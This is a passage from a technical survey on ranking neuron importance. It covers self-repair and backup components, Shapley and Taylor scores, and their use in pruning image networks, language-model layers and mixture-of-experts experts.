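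The Shapley values in the new network were closer to zero, as one would expect if more filters could supply the same signals. The network withstood the removal of almost half its filters, starting with those of lowest value, and was more robust than the original to losing high-value filters. But removing the top 30 filters, about 1% of the total, destroyed its performance.

Dropout may explain this result. Dropout with a probability of one half trains the network to work without a random half of its filters. The chance that it removes any particular set of 30 filters together is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion, so the network almost never trains without that set. A network can therefore be very robust to random damage and still fail when someone removes its highest-ranked neurons.

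### Backups that appear after ablation

Language models can develop redundancy even when trained without dropout. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that ablating one attention layer of such a model caused another to compensate. This effect, called self-repair, complicates ranking because the measured damage from an ablation is what remains after the rest of the network has responded.

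The best-known example involves attention heads, the parallel units in an attention block, rather than MLP neurons. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Three heads help write that name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the logit difference between the two names is 2.57, and that ablating all three heads lowers it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

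Gong and colleagues prove that scores from the intact model can fail to distinguish a backup component from an irrelevant one. A completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and leave-one-out score as a component that never does anything. The difference appears only after the main components are removed.

Their method therefore measures each candidate twice, in the intact model and after removing a chosen set S of main components:

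score of u = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

In the example with duplicates, if S contains only A, B's effect grows from 0 to 30 while C's stays at 10. This growth combines interactions of every order between B and A, so it can reveal a neuron that backs up a whole group, whereas the second-order formula discussed earlier covers only pairs.

They tested how well the score separates the eight known backups from the other 133 candidate heads by measuring the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head. Guessing would give 0.5. Their method reached 0.941, while the best score from the intact model, the gradient-based method AtP*, reached 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, gave about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

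AtP* itself reached 0.938 when Gong and colleagues compared its scores before and after the removal. This is encouraging for ranking neurons, because there are usually too many to ablate one by one, let alone twice. The poor result from the intact model seems to come mainly from where the gradients were calculated, not from using gradients. Someone still has to supply the set of main components for the method.

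If two active neurons supply the same signal, both help to produce the output, and equal credit is reasonable. A Shapley value may also divide the credit equally when one neuron is a dormant backup, silent until the other fails. The equal split is then a correct measure of which neurons could sustain the behaviour, but not of which neurons produced it on this occasion.

### Counterweights

Some apparent repair may involve no backup. Suppose that one neuron adds 4 to a logit difference and a later neuron always subtracts a quarter of what the first one adds, so the intact difference is 3. Ablating the first neuron lowers the difference by 3 instead of 4. It looks as if the network had repaired one unit of damage, but the later neuron has only stopped subtracting.

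Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two MLP neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these core neurons by degrees. On their scale, λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when the signal no longer separates true from false, and −1 when it is that of the opposite answer. They propose that a later unit's contribution to the answer follows a straight line:

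contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the unit's contribution independent of the core. A unit with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core in the intact model and opposes it less as the core's signal weakens. Of 81 later units that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the two half-way doses, depending on the model.

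The straight line can also explain a backup unit that looks dormant. If a unit's own contribution is 1 and γ is −1, its total contribution is 0 in the intact model and 1 when λ is 0. The total rises because the two effects no longer cancel, not because the unit has switched on.

When the response is linear, the gradient in the intact model already includes it. In the example above, the first neuron's Taylor score is 4 × 0.75 = 3, which equals the effect of removing it. If a backup stays inactive until the neuron is removed and then adds 3, the effect of removal is 1 but the Taylor score is 4. First-order scores are therefore reliable for neurons with counterweights but can be badly wrong for neurons whose backups switch on abruptly.

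The evidence that one mechanism explains all self-repair is weaker than the evidence that counterweights exist. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth, so the proportions may not hold for other neurons. They also acknowledge that the half-way doses show only that the response is smooth. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the repair comes from the release of suppression. They used sentences like the one about Mary and John, and ablated the heads that retrieve the right name. When they removed ten such heads from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network made up 0.97 of the lost logits. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the predicted name but did so less after the ablation, and 0.51 came from the net response of all the other heads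 and MLP layers. That response could include both backups and further counterweights, so we can't tell from these figures how common each is.

Gupta and colleagues also found that repair depends on model size. They compared six Pythia models in cases where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network more than made up the loss, and the final difference rose about 0.05 above its original value. In the largest, with 12 billion, the final difference fell by about 0.38. The smallest model applies about 1.1 logits of suppression before removal, compared with 0.2 in the largest, so it has more to release. Heads with the same direct contribution can therefore have a leave-one-out score near zero in a small model and a substantial one in a large model.

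Later layers also oppose earlier ones without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare what successive layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2, so each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous one added. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. However, the pattern is absent from GPT-2, where much of the research on self-repair took place, so it cannot explain self-repair in general.

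### A spectral definition of redundancy

All the definitions of redundancy so far depend on removing neurons or estimating the effect of doing so. Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, instead defines a redundant neuron by how little it takes part in the way a layer rearranges the relationships among its neurons. The calculation has four steps:

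1. Record each neuron's value before and after the nonlinearity on a set of inputs, and standardize the values so that only their pattern matters.
2. Build one graph from the values before the nonlinearity and another from those after it, linking each neuron to the neurons with the most similar patterns.
3. Find the directions in which the two graphs differ most.
4. Use these directions as coordinates, and score each neuron by its average squared distance from its neighbours in the first graph.

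A direction here is a list x with one number for each neuron. Step 3 looks for lists that make the following ratio large:

(xᵀ L_before x) / (xᵀ L_after x)

Each L is a matrix called a graph Laplacian, and xᵀLx sums the squared differences in x between linked neurons, weighting stronger links more. The ratio is large when neurons with very different values in x had strong links before the nonlinearity but not after it. Neurons that contribute little to these changes get low scores, and Wang deletes them in rounds, recomputing the scores each time.

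Wang tested the score on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, by temporarily ablating groups of units without retraining. Ablating high-scoring groups reduced accuracy by 0.719 percentage points more than ablating low-scoring ones. The difference is statistically very clear but small.

The definition also leaves out what happens after the layer. A neuron with an outgoing weight of zero has no effect on the output but can still get a high score if its relationships with other neurons change. Ancona and colleagues made the same objection to scores based on incoming weights or on how often a neuron is active. Conversely, a ReLU neuron whose input is always positive has the same pattern before and after the nonlinearity, so it may get a low score even if it carries a signal that no other neuron carries.

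Wang's pruning results are mixed. The language model TinyLlama's score on a sentiment task fell from 93.0% to 87.7% after it lost 53% of its parameters and was fine-tuned further, only slightly lower than with 37% removed. BERT-base, an older language model, lost 40% of its prunable units and improved slightly on two of six language tasks, but its score for judging grammatical acceptability fell from 0.56 to 0.40. These experiments do not compare the spectral score with Taylor scores or random deletion, so they show that the networks had redundant neurons but not that the spectral score is especially good at finding them.

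## Using the rankings to shrink and reshape networks

To make a network smaller, engineers remove its lowest-ranked neurons and train the rest to make up for the loss. They usually do this in rounds. In the 2019 method of Molchanov and colleagues, each round on ImageNet has four steps:

1. Train the network on 30 minibatches of 256 images, making only small changes to the weights.
2. On each minibatch, compute every filter's squared Taylor score from the gradients that training needs anyway.
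3. Average the scores over the 30 minibatches.
4. Remove the 100 filters with the lowest averages, whichever layers they are in.

The rounds stop when the network reaches a chosen size, and fine-tuning then continues. Removing 10,000 filters takes 100 rounds and 768,000 images, about 60% of one pass through ImageNet. The full schedule is 25 passes, so nearly all the training comes after the last removal. Molchanov and colleagues also tried pruning for as long as the loss stayed below a threshold, but this worked slightly worse than fixing the size in advance.

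### Whole neurons and scattered weights

Removing a neuron deletes a row of weights from one matrix and a column from the next, so both matrices get smaller. A layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 neurons and 1,000 outputs needs two million multiplications per example, and deleting 300 neurons reduces this to 1.4 million. Setting 30% of the individual weights to zero instead leaves the matrices the same shape, so ordinary software still does all two million multiplications. Special software can skip the zeros, but tracking their positions takes time.

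Pruning filters reduces computation more when the pruned convolutional layers are consecutive, because the computation each filter requires depends on how many filters feed into it. Keeping 75% of the filters in every layer leaves about 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of the computation.

Scattered removal does less damage, however, because it can remove the least useful weights anywhere in the model. Ding and colleagues measured the trade-off by removing 37.5% of LLaMA-2-7B in different ways. For scattered removal, they used SparseGPT, a method based on Optimal Brain Surgeon that also adjusts the remaining weights. For structured removal, they deleted whole layers. They computed perplexity on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

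| How the 37.5% was removed | Perplexity | Seconds per 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered weights only | 13.6 | 3.31 |
| Half scattered weights, half layers | 18.3 | 2.73 |
| Layers only | 38.1 | 2.21 |

A model with only layers deleted ran 50% faster than one with only scattered weights deleted, but its perplexity was nearly three times as high. Deleting scattered weights is therefore better for saving storage than for saving time.

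### One ranking for all the layers

If scores are comparable across layers, a single ranking determines how many filters each layer keeps as well as which ones. Suppose one layer's filters score 9, 7, 6 and 5, and another's score 8, 2, 1 and 1. Removing the four lowest-scoring filters overall takes one from the first layer and three from the second, and their scores total 9. Removing the two lowest from each layer would take filters whose scores total 13.

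Molchanov and colleagues designed their gate score for this kind of global ranking. Shapley values computed in a separate game for each layer can't be compared across layers, because their scale depends on the layer's width. Adamczewski and colleagues use such games, with validation accuracy as the value function, so their rankings can be used to choose which filters to remove from a layer, but the number to remove must be set another way.

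### Compression of image networks

ResNet-101 was the largest ResNet that Molchanov and colleagues pruned. The table gives billions of operations per image (GFLOPs), and the time is for a batch of 256 images on one graphics processor.

| Filters kept | GFLOPs | Parameters | ImageNet error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.80 | 44.7 million | 22.63% | 380 ms |
| 75% | 4.70 | 31.2 million | 22.65% | 314 ms |
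| 55% | 2.85 | 20.7 million | 24.05% | 262 ms |
| 40% | 1.76 | 13.6 million | 25.84% | 223 ms |

Removing the first quarter of the filters barely reduced accuracy and eliminated 40% of the operations, but running time fell by only 17%. A pruned network with fewer operations can even be slower than one with more. When Molchanov and colleagues pruned only the skip connections, which carry signals around each block of layers, the network needed 5.19 GFLOPs and took 239 ms. A version pruned throughout needed only 2.47 GFLOPs but took 251 ms, with almost the same error. The skip connections probably require moving a lot of data through memory, which operation counts don't include.

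Parameter counts can also be misleading. Removing half the neurons of VGG11 eliminated 76% of its parameters but only 9% of its operations, and raised its error from 29.16% to 29.35%. Most of VGG11's parameters are in its last, fully connected layers, which use each weight once per image, while a convolutional filter applies its weights at every position.

Adamczewski and colleagues used Shapley values to prune VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. One pruned version had a quarter of the original 15 million parameters and a third of the operations, and its error rose only from 5.36% to 5.67%. A much smaller version, with 0.68 million parameters, had an error of 7.91%. Dirichlet pruning, an earlier method, produced a network with more parameters (0.84 million) and a higher error (8.48%), but slightly fewer operations.

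Adamczewski and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet are less impressive. Removing 58% of the operations raised the error from 23.87% to 25.20%, while a competing method, ResRep, removed 55% without raising it. Removing 59% with the Shapley ranking raised the error to 27.4%, a jump too large for the ranking alone to explain. They also ran three estimators of the Shapley value and reported the best result, which slightly favours their method.

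Shapley values seem to do better than Taylor scores on ResNet-50, though the comparison is uncertain. The Taylor method of Molchanov and colleagues had an error of 25.50% after removing only 45% of the operations. The two groups trained their pruned networks separately, however, and differences in retraining can easily change the error by a percentage point. ResRep's result also shows how much the rest of the procedure matters.

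### Does the ranking matter after fine-tuning?

Some researchers have found that, given enough fine-tuning, removing neurons at random works as well as removing them by rank. This seriously challenges the use of any importance score in pruning. The finding is plausible because a redundant network has many good subnetworks, and long training can let the remaining neurons take over the deleted ones' functions.

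Molchanov and colleagues tested the related claim that the weights kept by pruning matter little and only the shape of the smaller network is important. They pruned ResNet-20, a small image network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, until about 35% of the filters remained in the pruned layers, fine-tuning it over 70 passes through the data. For each pruned network, they then trained a new network with the same layer widths from scratch.

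| Ranking | Accuracy after pruning and fine-tuning | Same widths, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.5% | 77.9% |
| Weight size | 62.0% | 62.1% |
| First-order Taylor | 89.8% | 88.2% |
| Measured cost of removing each filter | 89.7% | 88.3% |

Random pruning did not catch up here, even after long fine-tuning, and ranking by weight size did even worse. The Taylor ranking beat random removal by 18 points with the inherited weights and by 10 points without them, so much of its value came from the widths it chose. The inherited weights added only 1.6 points to the Taylor network. The random results varied a lot between runs, and this is one small network, but the experiment suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Random removal may do well when someone has already set sensible widths, but badly when it also has to determine them.

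Ancona and colleagues accept that random pruning can match other methods after enough fine-tuning, but argue that this fails when training data are scarce. Fine-tuning is then impossible or ineffective, so the initial damage from pruning remains. In their tests under these conditions, Shapley values outperformed the other rankings. Estimating the values takes only about 100 images.

The choice of ranking matters when the pruned network isn't fine-tuned. Molchanov and colleagues pruned LeNet3, a network with two convolutional layers, and left the remaining weights unchanged. First-order Taylor scores allowed nearly as many removals as direct measurement before the loss reached a set limit, while ranking by weight size was no better than chance. The low-data argument is therefore a reason to use a good ranking, but not to prefer Shapley values over Taylor scores.

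### Removing neurons and layers from language models

Language models are often closer to the low-data case, because fully retraining one takes so much computation that many pruning methods avoid it. LLM-Pruner, a method from 2023, removes the attention heads and MLP neurons with the lowest Taylor scores. Ding and colleagues describe its standard settings as leaving the first four and last two layers untouched. They had to set the pruning ratio to 24% to reduce LLaMA-2-7B from 6.7 to 5.5 billion parameters, a cut of only 18%. After pruning, LLM-Pruner uses LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

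Removing neurons speeds up a language model less than removing layers does. A graphics processor can compute the neurons of one layer in parallel, but it must run the layers one after another. In tests by Ding and colleagues, removing layers steadily reduced the running time, while LLM-Pruner and two other methods that narrow the layers brought limited gains. At 4.3 billion parameters, their layer-pruned model also had a much lower perplexity on newspaper text than the model pruned with LLM-Pruner.

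Their method ranks whole layers by the surrogate-based Shapley estimates described earlier. Among the baselines, Shortened-LLaMA ranks layers once by how much perplexity depends on each, which amounts to a fixed leave-one-out ranking, while SLEB updates its scores after every removal. The table gives the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText2 without fine-tuning.

| Layers removed | Shortened-LLaMA | SLEB | Ding and colleagues |
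|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 36.4 | 19.5 | 18.9 |
| 9 | 82.0 | 27.5 | 24.6 |
| 12 | 304.5 | 58.1 | 38.1 |

The fixed leave-one-out ranking fails badly once many layers are removed. It removes twelve consecutive layers, 18 to 29, probably because neighbouring layers are redundant with one another. The Shapley-based ranking spreads its twelve removals between layers 8 and 27.

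The advantage over SLEB is smaller and less certain. Ding and colleagues repeated the calculation with different calibration texts and different numbers of measured coalitions. With nine layers removed, the perplexity stayed between 24.6 and 25.8, below SLEB's 27.5. With twelve removed, it ranged from 38.1, the figure in the table, to 61.9, which is higher than SLEB's. On Llama-3-8B with twelve layers removed, SLEB had the lower perplexity on WikiText2, 127 against 305, but did worse on two other text collections.

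The differences between methods are also smaller on tasks than on perplexity. LLaMA-2-7B averaged 61.9% over nine tasks before pruning. Removing six layers lowered the average to 52.3% with the Shapley-based ranking, 51.4% with SLEB and 50.5% with Shortened-LLaMA. The drop was about ten points in each case, so the choice of method mattered much less than removing six layers without retraining.

### A separate budget for each layer

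Shapley values can also be used to set how heavily to prune each layer, while another method chooses which weights to remove. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, do this with a method called SV-NUP. The players are again whole transformer layers, and the value function is 1 divided by the perplexity. To save computation, the method estimates each layer's value by switching on and off only that layer and its nearest neighbours, in a window of three, five or seven layers, and keeping the rest active. With 32 layers and a window of five, this takes at most 1,024 evaluations, compared with over four billion for the exact values.

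The method then converts each layer's value φₜ into a share of weights to remove:

ρₜ = ρ − aₜ + average of a over all layers

aₜ = 2λ × (φₜ − lowest φ) / (highest φ − lowest φ)

ρ is the target share of weights to remove from the whole model, and λ limits how much that share can differ between layers. With a target of 70% and λ = 0.1, aₜ runs from 0 for the least valuable layer to 0.2 for the most valuable. If the average of aₜ is 0.1, the least valuable layer loses 80% of its weights and the most valuable loses 60%.

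Sun and colleagues combined these budgets with existing methods that remove scattered weights. One of these, Wanda, ranks each weight by its size times the strength of its input. The results for LLaMA-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.68 before pruning, were as follows.

| Method | 50% of weights removed | 70% of weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda, equal budgets | 7.09 | 70.84 |
| Wanda, Shapley budgets | 7.06 | 34.95 |
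| SparseGPT, equal budgets | 6.87 | 18.42 |
| SparseGPT, Shapley budgets | 6.83 | 15.10 |

The budgets made a large difference at 70%, especially for the weaker method, but almost none at 50%. With SparseGPT on the smaller OPT-2.7B, they raised perplexity at 50% from 12.06 to 12.98.

The evidence that the gain comes from Shapley values is weaker. Sun and colleagues compared their budgets with OWL's, which are unequal and based on unusually large activations, but only at 50%, where there was little to gain. At 70%, all the baselines had equal budgets, so the results show that unequal budgets help at high compression, but not that setting them requires Shapley values.

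### Removing experts

In mixture-of-experts models, the experts are the natural players. Each token passes through only a few experts, but all of them usually have to be in memory. Removing experts therefore mainly saves memory, and it may not reduce the computation per token if the router still selects the same number of experts for each token.

*Discovering Important Experts for Mixture-of-Experts Models Pruning Through a Theoretical Perspective* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Shapley-MoE, which estimates the experts' Shapley values by sampling. To reduce computation, it cuts each sampled order short, as Ghorbani and Zou do with filters, and uses the router's probabilities to sample important sets of experts more often.

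Huang and colleagues removed a quarter of the experts from the 57-billion-parameter model Qwen2-57B-A14B. Perplexity rose by 0.92, and the model kept over 96.4% of its original average accuracy on tasks it was given without examples. At that rate, a model that scored 70% before pruning would score about 67.5% after it. They report better results than earlier expert-pruning methods, which used simpler scores or exhaustively tested sets of experts. The loss is much smaller than in the layer-removal experiments, perhaps because the remaining experts in a layer can still process every token, while nothing replaces a deleted layer.

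### Removing high-ranked neurons to improve a model

All the methods so far delete neurons, layers or experts with low scores. Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, instead delete neurons with high scores. They suspect that some influential neurons encode patterns that helped the model on its training data but cause errors on a new task.

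Ali and colleagues score neurons with integrated gradients. The method scales a neuron's incoming weights from zero up to their actual values and averages the gradient of the model's highest logit along the way. That logit belongs to the model's top answer, right or wrong, so a high score means that a neuron is influential, not that it is helpful. To find out which influential neurons do harm, they try removing the top-scoring 5% to 40% of neurons from one MLP layer at a time, and keep the combination of layer and percentage that gives the best accuracy. Scoring takes under a minute for ten example questions.

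Removing neurons chosen by their rankings raised accuracy on every task tested with three recent instruction-following models. Llama-3.1-8B went from 75.2% to 82.4% on yes-or-no questions about short passages, and from 63.5% to 66.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B went from 42.5% to 52.9% on a task that sorts film reviews into five grades. Removing random neurons barely changed accuracy, so the gains depend on which neurons are removed.

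But the neurons may be harmful only on some tasks. Ali and colleagues choose the layer and percentage separately for each task, and a neuron that worsens answers about film reviews may be useful for other tasks. All the tasks are multiple choice, so some of the gain could also come from correcting a preference for certain answer options. The method also needs slightly more supervision than Ali and colleagues suggest, because choosing the best layer by accuracy requires labels, even though scoring the neurons does not. Ten questions allow only eleven possible accuracies, so many combinations of layer and percentage must tie, and it is surprising that the choice carries over to new questions as well as it does.

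A signed score for the correct answer would identify such neurons more directly. Ghorbani and Zou, for example, used negative Shapley values to repair their gender classifier.

### Protecting neurons while a network learns new tasks

A ranking can also help choose which neurons to leave unchanged. A network that learns tasks in sequence tends to forget the earlier ones, because new training overwrites weights it used for them. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* proposes freezing the weights of the most important filters after each task. The players are all the convolutional filters, and the value function is performance on the current task, with absent filters mean-ablated. The bandit algorithm of Ghorbani and Zou identifies the top fraction of filters to freeze.

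The main test divides ImageNet's thousand classes into ten tasks for ResNet-18. When the network is given the task each image belongs to, it reaches 57.8% accuracy with no loss on earlier tasks. NFL+, the best competing method that stores no old images, reaches 51.4%. WSN, which like the tested method freezes a subnetwork for each task, reaches 48.7%. WSN loses no accuracy on earlier tasks either, so freezing explains the absence of forgetting, and the choice of what to freeze may explain WSN's lower accuracy.

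In the harder version, the network has to choose among all the classes it has seen so far. The paper gives the Shapley method's accuracy as 41.3% in one table and 39.4% in another, against 38.4% for NFL+. The lead is either 2.9 points or 1.0 point, and the accuracy of NFL+ varied by nearly four points between runs. The Shapley method takes about 24% more computation.

The experiments don't show whether Shapley values are necessary. Freezing the same share of filters by Taylor score would test this with less compute. The closest baseline, elastic weight consolidation, uses Fisher information to identify important weights and penalizes changes to them instead of forbidding them. It reached only 7.5% in the harder version, but because of that difference, its poor result is weak evidence about the ranking.

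### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, has a learned curve on each connection where an ordinary network has a single weight. Each neuron adds up the outputs of its incoming curves. Researchers can often replace the curves with familiar functions, such as a sine or an exponential, and read the network as a formula, which gets shorter with each neuron they remove.

*Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* introduces ShapKAN, which addresses a weakness of the standard pruning method, whose scores depend on the range of the input data. ShapKAN treats the neurons of one hidden layer as players and the network's average output as the value function. It prunes one layer at a time, starting with the one nearest the input, and calculates Shapley values exactly for layers with fewer than eight neurons.

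The paper tests this on networks with five hidden neurons that learned known formulas, such as x₁ × x₂, from inputs between −1 and 1. It computes the scores on the full range and on each half. ShapKAN's rankings changed less between these ranges than the standard rankings did, and networks pruned with ShapKAN's rankings had lower errors after retraining.

However, the value function can miss important neurons. In these networks the output is the sum of five curves, one for each hidden neuron, so the neurons don't interact in the average output. By the paper's formulas, each neuron's Shapley value equals its leave-one-out score, which is the average height of its curve. A neuron whose curve swings between −5 and 5 but averages zero would get a value of zero, although the formula may depend on it. Using prediction error as the value function would avoid this problem, but it requires the correct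 answers.

### Are smaller networks easier to interpret?

Pruning probably makes KANs easier to understand, since a formula with two terms is easier to read than one with five. In ordinary networks, having fewer neurons does not make any one of them easier to understand, and pruning removes the neurons that a researcher could most safely have ignored. After Molchanov and colleagues removed half the filters of ResNet-101, importance was spread more evenly across the remaining ones, which leaves a researcher with fewer filters to study but less reason to skip any of them. Some may even be harder to describe, if fine-tuning has added the functions of deleted filters to their own.

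Fine-tuning may also lead the pruned network to reach the same answers in a different way, so a finding about the pruned network need not hold for the original. Researchers who want to explain the original model therefore keep its weights fixed, as Arora and colleagues did with verb agreement. The difference doesn't matter to an engineer who plans to use the pruned network and so needs to explain only that one.
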